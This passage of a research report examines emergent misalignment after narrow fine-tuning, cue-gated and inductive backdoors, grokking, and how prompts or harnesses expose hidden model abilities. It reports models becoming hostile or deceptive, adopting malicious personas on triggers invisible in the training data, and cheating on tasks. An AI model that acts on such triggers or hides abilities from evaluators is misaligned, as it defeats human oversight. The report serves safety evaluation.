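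*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety alignment, the earlier training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Erosion probably contributes, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. But Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had little or no safety training to erode, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

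Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, not a switch to an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data, and found that closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead prompted models to be evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across models and averaged close to zero.

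These measurements are evidence against a complete switch, but they are compatible with a character that different inputs activate to different degrees. In the rank-one adapter, *a* · *x* should be largest for inputs that resemble the training data, so the push along *b* would be strongest for those inputs. A prompt telling the model to give evil answers applies equally to every question, so there is no reason to expect its effect to depend on a question's distance from a dataset the model has never seen.

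### Why training picks the general change

A model could learn to write insecure code without changing how it behaves on other subjects. But the training data doesn't reward it for limiting the change, because all 6,000 examples are about code, and its loss on them stays the same if it becomes hostile on other subjects. Selection in the hornworm experiment was one-sided in the same way.

This explains why training can produce a general change, but not why a general change would be more likely than a narrow one. One explanation is that the examples are evidence about who wrote them. Suppose the initial odds are a million to one against a malicious author, and each insecure answer is five times as likely to come from a malicious author as from a helpful one. Ten independent answers multiply the odds by 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, which makes a malicious author roughly ten times as likely as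 a helpful one. If the user asked for insecure code to teach a class, both authors would write it, so the odds would hardly change. Gradient descent doesn't calculate these odds, but a change that makes a malicious author more likely under the model improves its predictions on every example at once.

Nadaf calls this the inference account, and his evidence for it is mixed. The first training step on insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers than a step on the same code requested for educational purposes. However, the difference was only about 7% of the movement the two steps had in common, and a step on harmless chat moved the model further than either. After full training, models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers at least as often (4.5–8.0%) as those trained on the insecure data (1.8–5.2%). Because this model didn't reproduce the original contrast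 between the two datasets, it is a poor test of an explanation for that contrast.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the general and narrow changes in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They produced a narrow change by penalising the model when its answers on other subjects moved away from those of the original model. The general change was more efficient (it lowered the training loss more than a narrow change of the same size) and more stable (disturbing it did less damage to performance on the training task). Dubiński and colleagues note that the two changes correspond to different directions in the model and that fine-tuning produces the general one by default.

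A narrow change needs a more complex mechanism than a general one, because it has to detect when to stop as well as push the model towards bad answers. Weight decay and the small steps of gradient descent both favour solutions closer to the starting weights, so the model keeps the simpler, general change until training penalises bad answers outside the narrow domain.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely the narrow and general effects are linked. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and tested them on others. If *p* is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and *q* the rate on another subject, the results approximately followed

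Φ⁻¹(*q*) = *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The slope *β* is how far behaviour on the other subject moves for each unit of movement on the training subject.

For a given pair of subjects, models of different sizes and from different developers mostly fell on the same line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of weight decay largely moved a model along that line, so less spillover also meant less learning of the intended behaviour. In one 14-billion-weight model, varying the weight decay changed the slope by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28, so developers can partly separate spillover from intended learning by choosing which layers to train. Predictions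 for a model left out of the calculation were much less accurate for unsafe advice than for sycophancy (excessive flattery).

This line may also explain a puzzling result about timing. Schreiber and Goldstein saved models throughout fine-tuning on insecure code and found that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before becoming measurably misaligned in general. They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. In five of the seven runs that showed emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

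Even if the general change is easier to learn, most of the spillover can become visible when the training task already looks almost finished. Suppose *β* is 0.77, as Mukherjee and colleagues found for one model and pair of subjects, and *q* is 2% when *p* is 93%. When *p* reaches 99.9%, *q* is about 21%, although both effects have been growing together from the start. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so this is only a possible way to reconcile their results.

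Training also seems more likely to spread a behaviour if the model learns it in its default persona. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on habits such as mentioning goblins, each under one system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message). Goblin mentions learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread to most other prompts, while those learned under prompts that gave the model a more unusual character tended not to spread. Before training, the researchers had measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The farther a prompt moved it, the narrower the habit tended to stay (a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other).

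Zhao and colleagues then added a penalty for changes to a reference persona. In a reinforcement learning experiment where the model had cheated on the task in 42–55% of its answers, the penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model still became more accurate. Like Soligo and colleagues' penalty, it makes training respond to behaviour that the examples alone don't test.

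### When a cue becomes the gate

If training includes both good and bad behaviour, the model can learn a gate between them, even when nobody intends it to. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, although no recipe had mentioned boredom or trips.

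The table shows similar results from several of their experiments. The last column gives the rate when the prompt contained a cue that resembled the harmful training data.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned, ordinary prompts | Misaligned, prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Recipes, 20% poisonous | 0% | 8.7% (one question) |
| GPT-4o | Chat with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
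| GPT-4o | Chat with 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code for educational use | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row complicates the original control experiment, in which training on insecure code for a legitimate purpose had seemed harmless. GPT-4.1 trained this way became misaligned when the test prompts also claimed an educational purpose, though GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. Mixing in harmless data seems to teach the model when to behave well without removing its tendency to behave badly.

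These triggers are easier to hit by accident than the Latin phrase. If one prompt in a thousand mentions the sea and 8.7% of the answers to those prompts are misaligned, users would get a misaligned answer about once in 11,500 prompts, which is an effective key size of about 13.5 bits relative to ordinary use. A test with a few hundred ordinary questions would probably miss the behaviour.

### Triggers that arise by inference

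A trigger can work even if it never appears in the fine-tuning data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (December 2025) call this an inductive backdoor. One experiment uses a film character who is a killer in the first film and a protector in a sequel. They fine-tuned a model only on the protector's benevolent goals, but the model adopted the killer's goals when a prompt gave the year in which the killer first appears.

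The examples are easier to predict if the speaker is this character, so fine-tuning strengthens that identity. Pretraining text has already linked the character to the films, and each film to a year and a set of goals. A new year can therefore select a version of the character that did not appear in the fine-tuning data. Someone who searched that data for the trigger or for harmful goals would find neither.

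The Gaperon developers had to show their models the trigger phrase thousands of times, because nothing in ordinary text connects those Latin words with French. In an inductive backdoor, the connection between trigger and behaviour comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning only makes it affect the model's answers. Both the gate and the mechanism use knowledge that was useful for predicting text, so this kind of backdoor is not evidence of dormant machinery.

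The same paper mixes 90 harmless questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, with 3,000 ordinary examples. The biographical questions all ask for the answer in an unusual format, which the ordinary examples don't. A model trained on this mixture behaves normally until a prompt asks for that format, then takes on the Hitler persona and gives misaligned answers on other subjects. The format appears in the training data, so only the harmful behaviour is inductive.

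Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that explains the unwanted behaviour. They told GPT-4.1 to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In most runs, the trained model rarely or never identified itself as Hitler when the instruction was absent, whereas models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. When the instruction was present, the rate was almost 100%. Instructions *never* to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back at substantial rates, as did some that shared only a few words with the original. The gate seems to respond partly to wording as well as meaning, which makes it hard to list the triggers in advance. Results differed greatly between training runs, and a second inoculation instruction worked much better.

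### How robust the effect is

Emergent misalignment is hard to reproduce in many models. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs with insecure code. Those two had 235 and 671 billion weights, and larger models were generally more susceptible. Training on other datasets, such as bad advice, causes it in much smaller models, so there is no fixed size below which a model is safe.

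*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and finds that newer models were not consistently less susceptible, although the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, showed the smallest overall effects. Qwen's score changed by only 0.001 on average. Gemma's changed by 0.079, but its score for deception alone rose by 0.425, so an average can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

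In other experiments too, the effect on a model's general behaviour depended on what it was trained to do. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* reports that models trained to be sycophantic or to invent facts carried those traits to new subjects more strongly than models trained to be evil. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests produced no misaligned answers in their main evaluation, but made it more deceptive in other tests.

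Some apparently misaligned answers may come from a model that has stopped working properly. All eight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* became less coherent after fine-tuning, and a confused answer can look like a harmful one. Most experiments therefore discard incoherent answers. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes, misalignment and incoherence rose together, and under 1% of answers were misaligned once they limited incoherence. The strongest results come from synthetic datasets in which nearly every answer is wrong in a similar way.

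Small details of those datasets can have large effects. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, and this reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. Wang and colleagues had reported that a misaligned GPT-4o returned almost to normal after 35 training steps on secure code, of four examples each. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported rapid recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

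## Abilities that exist before ordinary prompts reveal them

Standard test questions did not reveal the harmful behaviour of models trained on partly poisonous recipes, and they can fail to reveal useful abilities in the same way. If such an ability shows up in a later test, it looks like a sudden gain. A jump in a test score can have three causes. The model may have learned the mechanism quickly, or it may already have had the complete mechanism before ordinary prompts began to activate it. The ability may also have grown smoothly while the score jumped because of how success is measured.

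A rough formula for a test score separates these possibilities:

score ≈ *r* × *a*ᴸ.

Here *r* is the chance that the prompt gets the model to use the right mechanism, *a* is the chance that the mechanism gets one step right, and *L* is the number of steps that must all be right. Fast learning is a rapid rise in *a*, and a mechanism becoming reachable is a rapid rise in *r*. If *L* is large, even a slow rise in *a* can make the score rise sharply. A trigger for an existing mechanism changes only *r*, so it can't explain every jump in the score.

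### How scoring can create a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks that language models seemed unable to do until they reached a certain size, such as adding three-digit numbers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. For example, if a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59% as the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. The average number of wrong digits falls evenly over the same range, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

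"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of long answers that were fully correct jumped with model size, but when the same answers were scored by how many tokens would need correcting, the improvement was smooth. Small tests also made the jumps look sharper, because a model that solves one problem in 1,000 will score zero on a 100-problem test about 90% of the time. With enough extra problems, even the smallest models did better than chance.

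Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these jumps appeared under just two scoring methods, which gave full marks for an exact match or the right multiple-choice option and nothing otherwise.

Critics have replied that partial credit can hide a real change. An answer of 8,237 instead of 1,237 has only one wrong digit, but it is off by 7,000. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps, which divides the total gain by the median step between models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give 8.5, which is below their threshold even though the last step is a gain of 70 points.

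Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The same threshold appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer, which can change smoothly. Scores rose gradually as the loss fell further, so this is evidence of a change in the rate of improvement rather than a sudden jump.

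The strongest evidence for real jumps comes from training the same model many times. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, models that differed only in their random seed (which sets the starting weights and the order of the data) fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. The two groups were still distinct when performance was measured on a continuous scale, using the model's loss on its worst digit.

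In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output table of a half-billion-weight language model with random numbers, then retrained it 80 times on each of several mixtures of news and MMLU questions. Guessing on MMLU would score 25%, but when MMLU made up 5% of the text, most runs scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero while others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored about 25% or better. Much of this jump therefore came from learning to answer in the required format, which is closer to a rise in *r* than to learning history or law.

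### Hidden progress before grokking

Grokking is when a network gets better at new problems long after it has learned its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues found it in small networks trained on tables of arithmetic (*Grokking*, 2022). One network learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. It trained on half of the possible problems and answered nearly all of those correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved in the first 100,000 steps and neared 100% only after almost a million.

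Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer network to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It scores each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* with terms of the form

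cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which are largest when *c* is correct. The network uses five values of *w*, called frequencies, and their combined scores single out one answer.

This allowed Nanda and colleagues to track the mechanism separately from the network's loss on new problems. Throughout training, they calculated how well the network would do with only those five frequencies in its output, and how well it would do without them. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training problems. It built the circular method between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its loss on new problems stayed high. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the loss on new problems suddenly fell.

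The mechanism was largely complete before the jump, and the network was already using it. As the mechanism developed, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the network's performance on the training problems. Training could therefore improve the circular method, which would have been impossible if a closed gate had kept the method from affecting the output.

These measurements relied partly on hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network. They also could not predict when the jump would come.

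Later work showed that the delay depends on training conditions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. They attribute grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, yet the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which grokking can also occur without weight decay. In that model, the delay depends jointly on the starting weights, the strength of the pattern, regularisation and the amount of data relative to the number of dimensions.

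It is harder to say whether language models grok during pretraining, because they usually see each text only about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined ten saved versions of a seven-billion-weight model that sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks. It found that performance on related test questions rose after the loss on groups of training texts had levelled off, and that the timing differed between groups. Meanwhile, the model came to send similar texts along more similar routes.

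Those rises are sharp partly because Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so each group had to improve at about that time. The change in routes is better evidence that the model kept reorganising internally. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found a similar delay for five grammatical patterns in models with 35 to 130 million weights. A comparison with random splits of the data showed that the sizes of the two groups of examples could not explain the delay.

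### An image model that could do more than its prompts revealed

A direct test for a rise in *r* is to save a model at many points during training and try several ways of drawing out the same ability. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* with a small diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise. They trained it on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, pairing each picture with a list of numbers describing its colour and size. They then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data.

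Their method places each result in a "concept space", here a graph with one axis for colour and one for size. Separately trained classifiers judge whether the generated circles are blue and whether they are small. Plotting both scores throughout training gives a path, which ends in the corner where both are 100% if the model learns to draw small blue circles reliably.

The path did not run straight to that corner. When the two colours were very different and the two sizes were similar, the model first responded to the request with large blue circles. When size was the more obvious difference, it drew small red ones. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation, because the model falls back on the nearest kind of picture from its training. They define a concept's signal as how much the picture changes when the concept changes:

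*σᵢ* = |∂*G*(*z*)/∂*zᵢ*|,

where *G* is the process that produces a picture from a list of concepts *z*. The model learned concepts with stronger signals faster.

At some point the path turned sharply towards the correct corner. Park and colleagues reproduced the path's shape with an equation in which the model's target moves from the wrong kind of picture to the right one along an S-shaped curve. The equation takes the time of the switch as an input, so it describes the turn but doesn't explain why it happens when it does.

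They suspected that the turn marked the point where the model became able to vary colour and size separately. To check, they tested saved versions of the model from five training runs, using two alternatives to the plain prompt. One added or subtracted the internal activity that represented a concept such as blue. The other, which they call over-prompting, exaggerated the requested colour. For example, it changed a mixture of 40% red, 40% green and 60% blue to 30%, 30% and 70%.

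With plain prompts, some runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, but others never did. Both alternatives to plain prompts worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, which was also when the path turned. Neither worked much earlier, so a strong push was not enough if the model lacked the ability.

Park and colleagues also found that training after the turn mostly connected the prompt to an ability that the rest of the network already had. In runs where plain prompts eventually worked, they took the part of the finished model that processes the prompt and put it into versions from earlier in training. Plain prompts then worked in versions from about the time of the turn onward.

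In this report's terms, the hidden ability was a shared mechanism. The model drew blue circles and small circles throughout training, and only the combination was new. Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism itself grew gradually in the grokking network, whereas Park and colleagues argue that their model acquired its ability suddenly, even at the level of internal activity. But Park and colleagues mainly measured the share of pictures that classifiers accepted, so a gradual improvement could have looked sudden as it passed the classifiers' thresholds.

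The delay was longer with photographs of celebrities. After two million training steps, a plain prompt did not produce a woman with a hat, a combination missing from the training pictures. Changing the model's internal activity did produce it, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. In another experiment with simple shapes, the word "red" was hidden in half of the prompts for red triangles. Over-prompting then produced blue triangles reliably after about 1,000 steps, while plain prompts failed in three of five runs even after 2,000.

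These experiments show that ordinary training can produce an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal, without anyone planting it. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens in large language models. The image model had two or three concepts with two values each, and the experimenters knew which combination was missing and which way to push the model. A language model has far more skills, and its users often don't know which of them to look for. Park and colleagues present their claim about generative models in general as a hypothesis. Experiments on language models provide better evidence about those models, such as the finding that base models reasoned much better with the right steering.

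### A prompt that changes a scaling curve

A different prompt can change how performance seems to depend on a language model's size. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of especially difficult tasks from BIG-Bench that Suzgun and colleagues (2022) used in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. One of them, Web of Lies, consists of puzzles such as this: Ann tells the truth, Bob says Ann lies, and Carol says Bob lies. Does Carol tell the truth? (She does.)

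With a standard prompt containing solved examples, PaLM models scored about 50% at every size, which is what guessing would give. When the examples showed the reasoning step by step, the score rose from about 45% for the smallest model to nearly 100% for the largest. Testing with only the standard prompt would have suggested that larger models were no better at the task.

A flat line at 50% can also hide progress in the individual steps. Suppose a puzzle takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *q*. Each mistake reverses the conclusion, so two mistakes cancel out. The chance of a correct final answer is

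½(1 + (2*q* − 1)ⁿ).

With four steps, a model that gets each one right 70% of the time scores 51%, which is too close to guessing to tell apart on a test of a few hundred questions. At 95% per step the score is 83%, and at 99% it is 96%. A step-by-step prompt could therefore raise the score a lot by making each step somewhat more reliable.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from getting the model to reason and how much from letting it store intermediate results in the written steps. As with "Let's think step by step", the smallest model gained nothing.

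### Working memory outside the model

Storage can matter even more in a long task. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test, ARC-AGI-3, on the same day, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with people.

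The two results came from different harnesses, the software that shows the model each new state of the game, passes its actions to the game and determines what it can see of its earlier work. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compresses older parts of a long conversation.

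The table shows Astra's scores with different settings for how much it reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. On the games it solved in both harnesses at the same setting, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

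OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising older material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's claim that these settings matter.

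Turning on two settings is a very small trigger when measured by key size, since choosing them takes only two bits. Those bits don't include the information that the harness then returns to the model at every turn, such as which objects move and which plans have failed. The model gained this information by playing that particular game, so it was in neither the settings nor the pretrained weights. A useful memory therefore has to be different for every game, unlike the phrase "Let's think step by step", which can be the same for every problem.

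Memory can greatly improve a model's chance of success without improving its skill at inferring rules. Suppose a game takes 100 actions, and a model without memory has to work out the rules again before each one. If it works them out correctly 98% of the time, it will get through the whole game without a mistake only about 13% of the time. If it can remember the rules after working them out once, its chance is 98%, because memory reduces *L*, the number of times it has to use that skill successfully.

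Replacing the saved reasoning with an equally long record from a different game could separate the two explanations. Much of the gain should remain if the saved reasoning merely puts the model into a better mode of thinking, but most of the gain should disappear if the model uses that reasoning as memory.

Which harness is better depends on what the test is for. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI by defending a standard setup, without any company's special settings, as the fairest way to compare models. OpenAI's preferred settings are closer to how it trains its models and how people use them. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

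Astra's score of 62.7% is the one comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because both come from the same harness. Some news coverage instead used Astra's 99.9%, which comes from a different harness. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large, and the difference between harnesses can't explain it.

### What triggers can predict about sudden gains

We can't tell from a low score alone how much a trigger could improve it. Suppose a model solves 2% of a set of problems. If its mechanism always works but the prompt activates it only 2% of the time, a better trigger could raise the score to 100%. If the prompt always activates the mechanism but the mechanism succeeds only 2% of the time, a better trigger can't help. TinyLoRA produced a large gain with thirteen numbers, which suggests that some models are closer to the first case on school maths. We don't know which case applied to the jump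 from apes to humans.

When an unusual trigger does work, the ability may soon appear in ordinary use. In the image model, over-prompting worked about 2,000 training steps before plain prompts did. But in some runs plain prompts never worked, so we can't be sure when, or whether, they will. For a large language model, the timing may depend less on training than on when somebody publishes a better prompt or builds a better harness.

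Triggers give no early warning of a mechanism that is still forming. Before about 6,000 steps, both alternative methods failed, with no sign that the ability was close. At that stage, it is more useful to measure partial progress, such as the number of correct digits in an answer or the strength of a known circuit. These measures are also easier to extrapolate, although even Nanda and colleagues' detailed measurements could not predict when grokking would occur.

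Triggers can add little once ordinary prompts reliably activate a mechanism, as they do in models trained to reason without being asked. At that point *r* is close to 1, and further gains have to come from better mechanisms or from outside help such as memory and tools.

### What evaluators can infer from a failed test

How much a failed test lowers the probability that a model has an ability depends on how often the test would detect the ability if it were there. Let *π* be the probability before the test, and *s* the chance that the test reveals an ability that the model has. After a failure, the probability is

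*π*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *πs*).

If *π* is 50% and an ordinary prompt reveals 30% of such abilities, a failure lowers the probability only to 41%. A failure with a method that reveals 80% of them lowers it to 17%.

Evaluators can estimate *s* by testing their methods on abilities they know a model has. For example, they could train a model to hide a skill unless a certain phrase is present, then see whether a colleague who doesn't know the phrase can recover the skill. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely planted skills resemble those that ordinary training left hidden. A method that easily finds one kind might still miss the other.

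Using several methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two independent methods that each reveal 80% of abilities both fail, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to about 4%. But in Park and colleagues' experiment, over-prompting and changes to the internal activity began to work at the same time, so a failure of the second method would have added little evidence to a failure of the first. Light fine-tuning, more attempts and a harness with better memory may each reveal different abilities. But a success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because a large enough change can teach the model the skill.

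When testing for a dangerous ability, evaluators should at least give the model the tools and memory that a capable user could supply, since a model that scores poorly without them might still succeed with them. They also need to give credit for partial success, because a score of "0 out of 50" can hide how close the model came.

The same precautions apply when test scores jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the jump remains with a different metric, a different subset of the questions and a different prompt, and whether the model's mechanism changes too. If the jump disappears with a different metric, it came mainly from the scoring. If a better prompt gets the same result from an older model, that model already had the ability. If neither happens, fast learning becomes a more likely explanation, but evaluators may not have found the right prompt.

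Trying more prompts does little to help evaluators find a planted password such as the Latin phrase. To rule one out, they would need evidence about the training data or the model's internal activity.
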